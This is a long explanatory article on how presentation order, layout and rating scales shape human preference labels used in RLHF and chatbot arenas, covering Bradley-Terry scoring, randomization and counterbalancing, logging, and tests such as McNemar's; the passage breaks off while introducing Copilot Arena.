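# Presentation order and rating interface as causes of human preference labels

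## How a preference label is made, and which causes the designer controls

A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt a person judged better, and sometimes how much better. The responses usually come from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies and researchers collect thousands of these labels, mainly to train language models to give responses that people like and to rank finished models against one another.

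Raters always judge responses through a screen. It shows two responses in some order, side by side or one above the other, with a question to answer and a scale that limits the possible answers. "Every interface shapes the preference it captures," Lambert writes in *Lecture 8* of a course on training models from human feedback. The strength of this effect has to be measured, and *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, acknowledges that subtle interface changes have had little study. The problem is more tractable than it sounds, though, because the designer chooses the order, layout and scale, and can change or randomize them.

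### One comparison, from prompt to record

In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert introduces the task with a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response attributes the color to Rayleigh scattering, in which molecules in the atmosphere scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. The other mentions light and "the atmosphere and stuff" and concludes that it's basically just physics.

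Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, using prompts from collections of real chatbot conversations. They generated responses with 17 language models and always paired responses from two different models.

Each response then gets a slot, which is its position on the screen (left or right, top or bottom) or in time (first or second). Most rating pages give the slots neutral names, such as "Response 1" and "Response 2". Some rule determines which text gets which name, and it may simply be the order in which a script loaded the files. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a more careful procedure for comparing long research reports, in which the software assigned the names at random for every pair and removed anything that could reveal which system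 had written which report.

The rater then reads the responses and gives an answer. On that page, the rater chose between two buttons, "Prefer Report 1" and "Prefer Report 2". Wang and colleagues offered six grades, from −3 for "Response 1 is much better than Response 2" to 3 for the reverse. There was no zero, so a rater who found the responses equally good still had to favor one. A scale with no option for a tie is called a forced choice. Raters could decline to grade a pair if neither response was valid. Other projects allow ties or use more grades.

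Suppose the Rayleigh response is in slot 1 and four raters answer −3, −2, −2 and 1. Wang and colleagues keep the three answers that agree most, which are −3, −2 and −2. They would discard the pair if those three answers were more than two grades apart. The three average −2.33, which rounds to −2, meaning that Response 1 is better than Response 2. Pairs whose average rounds to zero stay in the published data but are not used in training.

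So far the number refers to slots, but training software usually uses a different format. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the documentation of a library for training language models, gives the standard record three fields: "prompt", "chosen" and "rejected". The −2 therefore becomes a record with the Rayleigh sentence under "chosen" and the vague one under "rejected". None of the fields holds the slot, the layout or the scale. Unless the people who collected the data keep those details elsewhere, nobody can later tell that the chosen response was shown first.

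As Lambert points out, a "chosen" label means only that the response was the better of the two shown, and both may be wrong.

### From labels to scores

Developers most often use these records to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. They then use the scores to train a language model or to select among its outputs. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

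The other use of preference labels is to rank models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website of the same name, where visitors type any prompt and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for one of the models, or presses "tie" or "both are bad", and only then learns which models they were. The site computes one score per model from the votes.

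Both uses commonly rest on the same formula, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

P(a beats b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_a and r_b are the scores of the two competitors, which are responses in a reward model and whole models in a ranking. The formula assumes that each competitor has a positive strength p, and that a's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength, p_a / (p_a + p_b). Writing each strength as e^r lets the score r be any number. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_a) then gives the line above.

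Suppose the Rayleigh response has a score of 1.5 and the vague one has a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73, so the model predicts that the Rayleigh response wins 73% of the time. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

The difference in scores can also be calculated from the chance. A chance of 0.73 corresponds to odds of 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, which is the original difference in scores. The logarithm of p / (1 − p) is called the log-odds. The log-odds are 0 for an even chance, about 2 for 88%, and about 3 for 95%. Chances below one half have negative log-odds.

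Log-odds are worth using because effects add up on this scale, while the same effect can change a percentage by different amounts depending on the starting point. If appearing first added 0.2 (an invented figure) to a response's log-odds of being preferred, the first of two equally good responses would see its chance rise from 50% to 55%. The Rayleigh response's chance would rise from 73% to 77%, and a response already at 95% would gain less than one point.

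Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty across the records, where each record's penalty is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The penalty shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if raters chose the Rayleigh response and 1.31 if they chose the vague one, so a surprising label changes the scores more than an expected one.

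That expression contains only the scores of the two texts, so if a rater clicked on the vague response because it came first, training still treats the click as evidence about the text. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in a footnote that raters might systematically value the response on the left more than the one on the right, so that the same text would earn a different reward in each position. They add that the usual practice is to assume one reward function for both positions.

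### The causal graph of a label

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one node to another wherever the first influences the second. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, drew one for preference labels that connects the prompt and the two responses to the label through two summaries. The contextual signal captures how much better one response meets the need in the prompt than the other. The artifact captures whatever in the responses does not depend on the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. Liu and colleagues assume that these two summaries together determine how likely each label is. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) instead divides the text into the intention behind the prompt and a remainder independent of it.

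A study of interfaces needs several nodes for the screen, but neither graph has one. In a fuller graph, arrows run to the label from the prompt, each of the two texts, the rater, the presentation order, the layout and the rating scale. Arrows also run from the prompt to both texts, because the models wrote them in reply to it. On Chatbot Arena, another arrow runs from the rater to the prompt, because visitors write their own prompts.

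Only some causes of a preference label are desirable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, consider a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts. That can be a real if weak preference, and training on it is defensible. They distinguish it from variation that follows the surface wording or the order of presentation, which a model should not learn. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately use the interface's influence. They redesign it so that people express their preferences in the form a learning algorithm assumes, while trying to leave the underlying preferences unchanged. Their tasks involve judging sequences of moves by a simulated vehicle, which is quite different from comparing two paragraphs, but the same premise applies: human feedback reflects both what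 people prefer and the interface through which they report it.

Presentation order is a cause of the label if changing the order, and nothing else, would change the chances of the label. For a rater seeing the sky pair for the first time, the position effect is the difference between the Rayleigh response's chance of winning when it is shown first and its chance when it is shown second. A rater can see the pair for the first time only once, so nobody can observe both outcomes. The practical alternative is to compare groups of judgements made under different orders.

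That comparison can mislead if the groups differ in some other way. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of the NVIDIA dataset above, reports that Response 2 won somewhat more often than Response 1 and offers two explanations. Raters may have favoured the response they read last. Or stronger models may have supplied more of the texts in slot 2, which would have made Response 2 win more often even if raters ignored order. In the second explanation, model strength is a confounder because it influences both the slot and the label, which makes the two look related.

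Randomization means setting a cause by chance. If a coin flip decides which response goes first, the model's strength, the prompt and the rater can't influence the order. Model strength can still affect the label, but it no longer confounds the effect of order on the label.

### Causes set at display and attributes of the text

The software sets the order, layout and scale when it displays the pair, and it can set them differently for the next rater without changing either response. For example, the Rayleigh sentence is the same whether it appears in slot 1 or slot 2. The same is true of the wording of the question and the moment at which each response appears. Unlike the others, the scale also determines which labels are possible, since a rater can't record a tie if the scale has no option for one.

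The effect of length is harder to isolate. To test whether raters like the Rayleigh response for its length, someone has to write a shorter one. Shortening it to "The sky is blue due to Rayleigh scattering" also removes the part about wavelengths, which was most of the explanation. If the shorter response wins less often, the cause could equally be the reduced length or the missing content. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that complete responses often need elaboration, so few are also succinct, and that it is hard to separate the effects of two attributes that nearly always vary together in the data.

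Comparing the long and short responses already in a dataset avoids the rewriting but reintroduces confounders. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who tend to ask about niche topics, receive responses full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other people do. An analyst who ignored expertise would overestimate how much people in general like jargon. A designer could break the link between expertise and receiving jargon by assigning prompts at random instead of letting raters write their own, but responses with more jargon would still differ from the others in other ways.

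Formatting belongs partly to the response and partly to the display. The asterisks that mark a phrase as bold are part of the text, so removing them means editing the response. But a designer can choose whether the page shows them as bold type or as bare asterisks, and could randomize that choice. Turning a paragraph into bullet points usually means rewriting its sentences, which changes the response as well.

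Display is also the designer's last chance to influence what the rater sees. Liu and colleagues randomly swap the order of the two responses in each pair, along with their labels, before training a reward model that reads both responses together. This keeps the model from favouring a position in its own input. But the raters have already chosen by then, so swapping doesn't remove any effect that the order on their screens had on their choices.

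## Randomizing the presentation order

The standard way to deal with a position effect is to randomize which response comes first. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for code suggestions inside a programmer's editor, but the practice is older than language models. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, describes a test from an international standard for judging transmission quality, in which people receive two samples in random order and rate the second relative to the first.

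Raters can still favour one slot when the order is random, but each response benefits from that slot about as often as the other does.

### Why a coin flip works

Choosing the presentation order by coin flip makes it independent of the prompt, the texts, the models and the rater, so none of them can be a confounder. A strong model may still appear in slot 1 more often than a weak one, but only by chance, and the imbalance averages out over many comparisons.

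Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give three conditions that together let an analyst interpret associations in preference data as causal. They state them for assigning texts to raters, but the same conditions apply to assigning slots. Unconfoundedness means that there are no confounders. Positivity means that each order has some chance of occurring. Consistency means that the recorded label is the one the rater gave under the recorded order. Assigning the order by coin flip ensures unconfoundedness and positivity, while consistency depends on the logging software.

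It remains to explain why the slot's own effect cancels. Swapping two responses produces a mirror image: whatever a gained from slot 1, b now gains. Suppose slot 1 adds β to the log-odds of whichever response occupies it, and write d for the difference in scores, r_a − r_b. Then

P(a wins when a comes first) = σ(d + β)

P(a wins when b comes first) = σ(d − β)

Take two equally good models, so that d = 0, and the invented slot effect of 0.2 from the sky example. Model a wins 55% of the time from slot 1 and 45% from slot 2. Its overall win rate depends on how often it comes first:

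| How often a comes first | a's win rate |
|---|---|
| Always | 55% |
| 80% of the time | 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45% = 53% |
| Half the time | 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 45% = 50% |

Over several thousand votes, a win rate of 53% looks like a small but real advantage. An analyst who saw only the wins and losses could not tell that it came from the presentation schedule.

Now suppose a is better, with d = 1 as for the Rayleigh response. It wins 77% of the time from slot 1 and 69% from slot 2, which averages 72.9%, just under the 73.1% it would get without a slot effect. Averaging over orders shrinks the gap slightly (attenuation), but it can't put the worse model ahead. Model a's average exceeds 50% only if σ(d + β) + σ(d − β) > 1. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), that is the same as σ(d + β) > σ(β − d), which holds exactly when d is positive. The left side is how often a wins from slot 1 and the right side is how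 often b does, so the average favors the model that wins more often from the same slot.

### Swapped search results

Radlinski and Joachims (2006) developed this idea for search engines in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*. Clicks are easy to collect and give some indication of which results people find relevant, but people also click on results because they are at the top.

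An experiment in which volunteers looked up information on Google illustrates the problem. Some volunteers saw the top two results in swapped order, and experts later judged which result was more relevant. In the swapped condition, when the lower result was more relevant, volunteers clicked on it in 9 of 36 cases and on the worse result above it in 12. Taken at face value, these clicks suggest that volunteers preferred the worse result. But clicks on the lower position alone do reflect relevance, since volunteers clicked there 25% of the time when it held the better result and 7% of the time (2 of 28 cases) when it held the worse one.

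An earlier method tried to solve the problem by inferring that when a user skipped one result and clicked on another below it, the lower result was better. Radlinski and Joachims point out that such inferences always contradict the order on the page, so a system learning from them could satisfy them all by reversing the ranking.

The FairPairs method randomizes the order of neighbouring search results. The search engine groups the results into pairs, starting at random from either the first or the second result, and swaps each pair with probability one half. No result moves more than one place. When a user clicks on the lower result of a pair, the system counts a vote for it over the one above. Clicks on the upper result don't count, because eye-tracking studies had found that people read from the top down and often don't look at the result just below the one they click.

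Every vote for one result in a pair over the other therefore comes from a page that showed the preferred result underneath. Votes in both directions are, in the paper's words, "affected by presentation bias in the same way". Some users may trust anything near the top of the page, but each result in the pair appears on top equally often, so neither benefits more from that trust.

Radlinski and Joachims also proved that the more relevant of two results will get more clicks in the lower slot than the less relevant one would get there, provided that the rest of the page varies independently of the pair's order. The proof assumes that the chance of a click depends only on how relevant the results are, not on which documents they are, and that a result's own relevance affects its clicks more than the relevance of the result above it does.

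They tested the method on a search engine for about 350,000 academic articles, with 44,399 queries over roughly three months. They had no expert judgements of relevance, so they took the result ranked fiftieth, presumably a poor match, and randomly swapped it with one of the top eight. When the swapped-in result was paired with a top-five result, users clicked on the lower position significantly less often if it held the swapped-in result. The data also supported the assumption about relative relevance. A better upper result slightly raised clicks on the one below it, perhaps because a poor result made people stop reading, but the lower result's own relevance had a much larger effect.

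Comparing two chatbot responses is a simpler case. The rater has only two texts to read and must give an explicit answer, so votes from both slots can count. But this case also relies on the assumption that identity doesn't matter, which is more questionable here than it was for search results.

### When one response gains more from coming first

Some responses may gain more than others from coming first. A long, thorough answer might gain a lot if readers tire and skim whatever follows, while a one-line answer might gain very little. Suppose models a and b have equal scores, but a's responses gain 0.6 log-odds from coming first and b's gain only 0.2. Model a wins σ(0.6) = 64.6% of the time when it comes first. When b comes first, b wins 55.0% of the time and a wins 45.0%. With perfect randomization, a's overall win rate is the average of 64.6% and 45.0%, or about 54.8%, despite the equal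 scores.

Randomizing the order gives a correct estimate of a's win rate averaged over the two orders, here 54.8%. That figure is evidence that a has the higher score only if we also assume that both responses gain equally from the slot.

We can't tell from the votes on these two models whether that assumption holds. If a's score were 0.2 higher and slot 1 added 0.4 to the score of whichever model was in it, a would win σ(0.6) of the time from slot 1 and σ(−0.2) from slot 2, which are the same percentages. Showing both orders to thousands more raters would only give us more precise estimates of those two percentages.

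Comparisons with a third model can show whether a and b gain unequally from the slot. Suppose model c has the same score as a and b. When a and b each face c from slot 1, a's log-odds of winning are 0.6 and b's are 0.2. When they face c from slot 2, they do equally well. If a were the better model and gained no more from the slot than b did, it would do better than b against c in both slots. An arena with many models therefore has the data to check for unequal gains, provided it recorded the slots.

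Survey researchers have formalized such checks for conjoint experiments, in which people choose between two profiles (two job applicants, say) whose attributes a computer has assigned at random. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) states the hypothesis of "no profile order effect", which is that swapping the left and right profiles doesn't affect which profile people choose, once the analyst has recoded the answers to follow the profile rather than its side. Because the researcher knows exactly how the computer made its random assignments, software can repeat the assignment many times, recalculate a statistic each time, and check whether the value from the real data stands out. If order has no effect, the real value comes from the same distribution as the recalculated ones.

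Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that order matters. To check whether some responses gain more from their slot than others, an analyst would have to compare the size of the slot effect between models, or between long and short responses.

Unfinished comparisons can also undermine randomization. The software randomizes the order of every comparison it displays, but the dataset contains only those that raters complete. If raters tend to give up when a poor response comes first, the poor response will come second too often in the completed comparisons. Counting abandoned comparisons separately for each order would reveal this, but only if the software logs them.

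### Ways to assign the order

The simplest design is to choose the order by a separate coin flip for each comparison. The published code of BigCodeArena, a site where visitors compare programs written by two models, does this. It picks one model by a weighted draw, then picks a rival, and finally swaps the two at random. Without this last step, some models would appear in slot 1 more often than others. An option doubles a model's weight in the first draw, which would help collect votes on a new model, but it doesn't affect the choice of rival. With ten models and one of them boosted, the boosted model has a 2/11 chance of being picked first and a 1/11 chance of being the rival. If the model picked first always took slot 1, the boosted model would be there in two thirds of its comparisons, and a slot effect of 0.2 would raise its win rate against equally good models from 50% to 51.7%.

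Independent flips leave some imbalance. In 100 flips, there is about a 96% chance that a comes first between 40 and 60 times. At 60, its win rate in the example becomes 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 45% = 51%, an error of one point. When the slot effect is small, this imbalance matters little, because the standard error of the win rate over 100 comparisons between equals is 5 points.

Counterbalancing removes this element of chance by planning the orders in advance. For each pair of models, the software can prepare blocks of four comparisons, two in each order, and shuffle the sequence within each block. Strict alternation would also balance the orders, but an observant rater could work out which slot held which model. With a slot effect of 0.2, perfect balance over 100 comparisons lowers the standard error only from 5.00 points to 4.97. If the effect were as large as in Copilot Arena, where programmers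 accepted the first suggestion 86% of the time, the standard error would fall to about 3.5 points. An analyst who logged the slots can get most of this benefit later by including them in the statistical model.

Software can also balance the orders within each rater. If a rater always clicks on the left response and judges ten comparisons between a and b, independent flips might put a on the left eight times and give it eight votes because of its position alone. With five comparisons in each order, a and b get five votes each. Balancing requires the software to track what each person has seen, and it is impossible for a visitor who casts a single vote.

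Balancing the presentation order can improve labels, but doesn't guarantee it. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested AI judges, which are language models that evaluate responses in place of people. The judges rated each item ten times by choosing among five descriptions of quality, which appeared either in ten balanced orders or in the same order every time. Balancing improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mainly for judges with a strong position bias. The results for the other four were inconclusive.

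#### Both orders, different raters

A project that collects several labels per pair can show half the raters one order and the other half the reverse. This balances the order within each pair, which matters for a reward model because it learns from individual texts. With a single label per pair, random order evens out the slot effect across the dataset, but each label still reflects the order its rater saw.

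*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) compared random ordering with averaging over both orders, using a small program trained to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. At one stage of its training, the program favoured whichever reply came first. It would have picked the human favourite 57.1% of the time if given each pair once in random order, compared with 64.7% when its scores were averaged over both orders. The arithmetic of averaging is the same for human ratings, although people differ from programs.

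*The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates the two influences with two equations. Let v be the average verdict in favour of slot 1, q the preference for a particular response and b the preference for slot 1. With that response in slot 1, v = q + b. With the order reversed, v = −q + b. Half the difference between the two verdicts gives q, and half their sum gives b. Suppose raters grade the sky pair from −3 to 3, with positive numbers favouring slot 1, and average 2 when the Rayleigh response comes first and −1 when it comes second. Then q is 1.5 and b is 0.5. This method needs at least two labels per pair, so a fixed budget covers at most half as many pairs as single labelling would.

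Randomizing the order will also make raters seem to agree less. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, collected 8 to 10 ratings for each of 200 recorded responses and a similar number for the text versions. Raters received the two responses in each comparison one after the other, in counterbalanced order, and tended to favour the later one. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that counterbalancing can cancel this tendency in aggregate results but inflates disagreement between individual raters.

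The extra disagreement between raters under a randomized order isn't a reason to go back to a fixed one. Suppose 70% of raters pick whichever of two equally good responses comes first. Two raters who see the same order will choose the same response 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and two who see opposite orders will do so 42% of the time. Agreement is higher with the same order only because the raters share a preference for the first position.

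#### Both orders, same rater

When the same rater sees a pair in both orders, differences between raters don't affect the comparison. Researchers routinely test AI judges this way. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each evaluated 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, they picked the same position both times, and so chose a different summary each time, in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the set-up.

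A person who rates the same pair twice may remember it, whereas a language model can start each request afresh. A rater who recognizes the sky pair might repeat the earlier choice to be consistent, which would hide the position effect, or might barely read the texts again. Statisticians call such influences carry-over. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) discusses a similar survey design and calls the assumption of no carry-over strong. Interviewing people again weeks later makes this assumption more plausible but often costs more.

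When each rater sees both orders, randomizing which comes first makes the first showings a sound experiment by themselves. The analyst can then compare the position effect in the first and second showings. A much weaker effect in the second would suggest that raters remembered their answers, and the analyst could then discard those showings. That would waste half the labels, so for human raters the better default is to show the two orders to different people.

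#### Three or more responses

Some tasks ask raters to rank several responses at once. Three responses have 6 possible orders and five have 120, so the software has to shuffle them instead of flipping a coin as it would for a pair. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), AI judges ranked five responses at a time, shuffled anew for every request. Across 15,000 rankings, responses ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, depending on their position. Without a position effect, the rate would be 20% for every position.

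To shuffle three responses correctly, a program fills the first slot at random from all three, the second from the remaining two, and the third with the one left. This gives six equally likely runs, one for each possible order. An easy mistake is to go down the list and swap each response with one drawn at random from the whole list. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely runs, which can't be divided evenly among the six orders, so some orders come up more often than others.

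Rotation balances the slots with fewer orders. The orders ABC, BCA and CAB put each response in each slot once, but B comes directly after A in two of them and never directly before it. If a strong response makes the next one look weak, a strong A will lower B's ratings, but a strong B won't lower A's. Adding the three reversed orders removes this asymmetry.

### What to record

The most important log entry is the order the rater saw. The software should take it from the finished page, not from the list used to build the page. Chi and colleagues logged which model was on top, how long each model took to respond, the length of each suggestion and a user ID. Broukhim and colleagues also recorded how many comparisons the rater had already done, how long each decision took and how often people replayed a recording.

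For a comparison of two texts, a sufficient record would contain:

- an identifier for the prompt, for each response and for the model version behind it
- the slot of each response on the finished page
- the button that the rater pressed, as well as the response that the software credited
- the rater's identifier, the number of earlier comparisons and the times of display and answer
- the version of the page and the scale
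- the rule that set the order, including the probability of each order and the block, if there was one
- comparisons that the rater skipped or abandoned

Keeping both the button and the credited response lets someone check later that the software translated one into the other correctly. The test from conjoint research involves repeating the random assignment, which requires the probabilities.

Analysts have to convert button presses into the responses they selected before calculating agreement between raters. If two people prefer the Rayleigh response but see it in different slots, one presses "Response 1" and the other "Response 2". In a balanced design, raters who agreed perfectly about the responses would press the same button only half the time. Broukhim and colleagues calculated one of their agreement measures from the raw button presses and got 0.01 for audio and 0.03 for text, on a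 scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They attribute these figures to the counterbalanced order.

They also recommend continuous ratings over a simple choice, since an analyst can adjust a rating for order afterwards but can't adjust a click. That is true of a single click, but if the slots are logged, a statistical model can estimate the slot effect across a large set of clicks and allow for it.

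### How randomization fails in practice

A script may flip the coin once and apply the result to a whole batch. Each order had an even chance beforehand, so a description of the method would still sound correct. But in a batch of 1,000 comparisons between the two equal models, model a comes first either every time or never, and its win rate is about 55% or 45%. The usual margin of error for 1,000 votes is about three points, so the analyst would confidently report a difference that doesn't exist. Flipping once per rater or once per day causes a milder form of the problem, because the order effect averages out only over many flips, however many votes there are.

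Another common risk is that the log stores the slots from before the shuffle. In the worst case, the rater presses "Response 1" and the software credits the text that was first in its original list, so the vote goes to the wrong response whenever the pair was swapped. If half the pairs are swapped, and leaving slot effects aside, a response that raters prefer 73% of the time would appear to win 0.5 × 73% + 0.5 × 27% = 50% of the time. If the software credits the right text and only the stored slot is wrong, the labels still record the rater's choice, but nobody can use them to measure the position effect.

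Pairs with an obvious answer can expose the worse of these errors. Broukhim and colleagues began each session with a pair containing one coherent and one nonsensical response, and excluded the 12 of 106 participants who preferred the nonsensical one. If the log ignored the shuffle, roughly half of attentive raters would appear to fail such a check.

A comparison schedule can fix each response's slot without anyone noticing. *The Format is the Filter* describes a tournament in which AI judges compared candidate responses two at a time. The software formed pairs in list order, so the top candidate was always Response A and the bottom candidate was always Response B. List order had almost nothing to do with quality. With four candidates, each should win about 25% of the time if position had no effect, but one judge chose the top candidate for 67.5% of prompts and another chose the bottom candidate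 for 44.6%. A team that adds its newest model to the end of a list and loops through the pairs would likewise always show human raters the new model in slot 2.

The order is also fixed when a chat service asks a user to compare a regenerated answer with the original. The new answer always comes second, and the user may have asked for it because they were dissatisfied with the first. Randomization can't produce the reverse order because the user has already read the original, so positivity fails. Other raters could judge the two answers in random order, although they wouldn't know what the user had disliked.

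File formats can cause a similar error. The standard training record lists the "chosen" response before the "rejected" one, so a script that displays the fields in file order will always show the previously preferred response first. Kirin made an equivalent mistake in the first version of the paper, testing the program with the human favourite always first. On the full test set, that procedure gives 94.9% accuracy. Reversing every pair lowers it to 19.2%, and in 75.8% of pairs the program favoured the first response in both orders.

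Kirin had run a check on 100 pairs and found that swapping the replies moved the scores in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. The check showed that the program responded to the content of the replies, but it couldn't detect a constant bonus for whichever came first. Reporting accuracy separately for each order would have revealed that bonus, and the same breakdown works for human votes.

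## Measuring the position effect in human votes

Randomizing the order also makes the position effect measurable. Strong responses then land in each slot about equally often, so if one slot still gets clearly more votes, its position is the reason. An analyst can measure the effect by counting the ordinary votes for each slot, or by collecting judgements of every pair in both orders and looking at the pairs where the verdict changed.

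### The share of votes for the first slot

If raters make a forced choice and slot 1 gets 55% of the votes, then on average a response wins 55% of the time in slot 1 and 45% of the time in slot 2. The position effect, which is the average gain from moving a response from slot 2 to slot 1, is therefore 10 percentage points, twice the amount by which slot 1's share exceeds 50%.

The share also depends on how evenly matched the responses are. With the invented slot effect of 0.2 log-odds, slot 1 gets 55.0% of the votes when the responses are equally good, 53.9% when their scores differ by 1, and 50.9% when they differ by 3. The raters' bias toward the first slot is the same in all three cases, but it rarely changes the outcome when one response is much better. Two projects whose raters behave identically can therefore report different shares if one project's responses are more evenly matched.

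Small effects take many votes to detect. With n votes, the standard error of the first response's share is about 0.5/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 votes. An analyst needs about 800 votes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true share of 55% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 20,000 to detect a true share of 51%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges compared responses to 29 questions. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the first response won the majority on 17 questions, or 59% (sign test, p = 0.46). That sample is too small to establish or rule out a substantial effect.

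These figures assume that votes are independent, but a single visitor who always clicks on the left response may vote 200 times. To account for this, the analyst can draw raters at random with replacement, recalculate the share from all their votes, and repeat this many times. The spread of these shares gives the margin of error.

Public arenas collect enough votes for analysts to detect small position effects. LMArena (2025), which runs Chatbot Arena, released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. With about 80,000 decisive votes, an analyst could detect an effect as small as one position winning 50.5% of them. The site launched a new interface on May 27, so the analyst could also count votes separately for the old and new pages. Any difference would be only suggestive, because the visitors and models may also have changed.

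Counting votes by slot measures the position effect only if the stored slots are the ones raters saw. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, combined three collections of human preferences, including one from LMArena, and report that people preferred Response B almost exactly 50% of the time. But Wedgwood and colleagues had assigned the labels A and B at random after people voted, so the split would have been about 50/50 even if everyone had clicked on the left response.

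In *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand persuasion, human annotators chose between two persuaders, and the correct answer was in the second position in most of the cases they saw. Annotators who favored the second position may therefore have just been answering correctly, and the paper warns readers to interpret the human figures with caution. Randomizing the order of each display would balance the positions of the correct answers over a large sample, but in a small one the analyst should check how often each position held the correct answer.

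### Pairs judged in both orders

Now suppose raters judge 1,000 pairs twice, once in each order, with these results:

| Verdicts on the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same response both times | 800 |
| First slot both times | 120 |
| Second slot both times | 80 |

Choosing the same slot twice means choosing a different response each time, so there are 200 reversals. The other 800 pairs gave one vote to each slot, so they don't affect the difference between the slots' vote totals. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, therefore uses only the reversals.

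If order had no effect, each reversal would be equally likely to favor either slot, like a coin flip. Out of 200 flips, we would expect 100 of each kind, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ¼), or about 7.1. The observed 120 is 2.8 standard deviations too high. McNemar's statistic is the square of that distance, which simplifies to

(120 − 80)² / (120 + 80) = 1,600 / 200 = 8

The usual threshold is 3.84, and chance alone would produce a value of 8 or more about 0.5% of the time.

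The position effect is (120 − 80) / 1,000, or 4 percentage points. Counting votes gives the same difference, since slot 1 received 800 + 240 = 1,040 of the 2,000 votes, or 52%, and slot 2 received 48%. If the 2,000 votes were unrelated, 52% would be 1.8 standard errors above one half, just short of significance. Judging the same pairs in both orders removes the noise from the chance assignment of responses to slots.

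The two counts also give the slot effect in log-odds. Write d for the difference in scores and β for the advantage of slot 1, as before, and assume that the two judgements of a pair are independent. Then

P(first slot both times) = σ(d + β) × σ(β − d)

P(second slot both times) = σ(−d − β) × σ(d − β)

Since σ(z) / σ(−z) = e^z, dividing the first line by the second gives e^(d + β) × e^(β − d) = e^(2β), and the difference in scores cancels out. Here the ratio is 120/80 = 1.5, so β is half the natural logarithm of 1.5, or 0.20. Unlike the share of votes, this estimate doesn't depend on how evenly matched the responses were, as long as the slot adds the same amount for every pair.

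#### Why the number of reversals can mislead

A high rate of reversals does not by itself show a strong position effect. Raters who ignored the responses and the slots and flipped a coin each time would reverse half of the 1,000 pairs, 250 in each direction, and McNemar's statistic would be 0. Careful raters might reverse only 30 pairs but choose the first slot in both orders for all 30. The statistic would then be 30, which is very strong evidence of a small position effect.

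In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), an AI judge compared pairs of political statements in both orders. It reversed its choice in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. In the first study, it favored the statement shown second by 3.6 points on a probability scale. In the other, the average preference was 0.3 points.

Order can still matter when reversals are equally common in both directions. When the same judge received 493 identical requests a second time, it picked a different winner in only 1.4% of them. Chance variation that small can hardly explain reversals in more than 8% of pairs, so order was presumably changing verdicts in both directions in the second study, and the changes nearly cancelled out.

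People's judgements can hide the same pattern. Suppose the two responses in every pair are equally good, but 70% of raters choose the first response on half the pairs and 70% choose the second on the other half. Overall, raters choose the first response 50% of the time, and McNemar's test detects no position effect. But raters still agree more often when they see a pair in the same order (58%) than in opposite orders (42%), as in the earlier example. Comparing these two rates reveals the order effect that the average conceals, and no one has to judge the same pair twice.

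Ties need separate treatment because a rater may choose the response shown first in one order and call the pair a tie in the other. This pattern favors the first slot but is not a full reversal. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* counts such pairs separately from reversals and from pairs judged equal both times. To use them in a test of position, an analyst also has to record which slot the rater chose in the order that wasn't a tie.

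### Programmers and the top suggestion

The largest effect in this section comes from Copilot Arena, an editor extension that Chi and colleagues built to compare code suggestions. Over three months, they collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 programmers working on their own code. When a programmer paused, the extension showed suggestions from two of ten models, one above the other. Pressing Tab inserted the top suggestion, pressing Shift+Tab inserted the bottom one, and either counted as a vote. Programmers who liked neither could keep typing.

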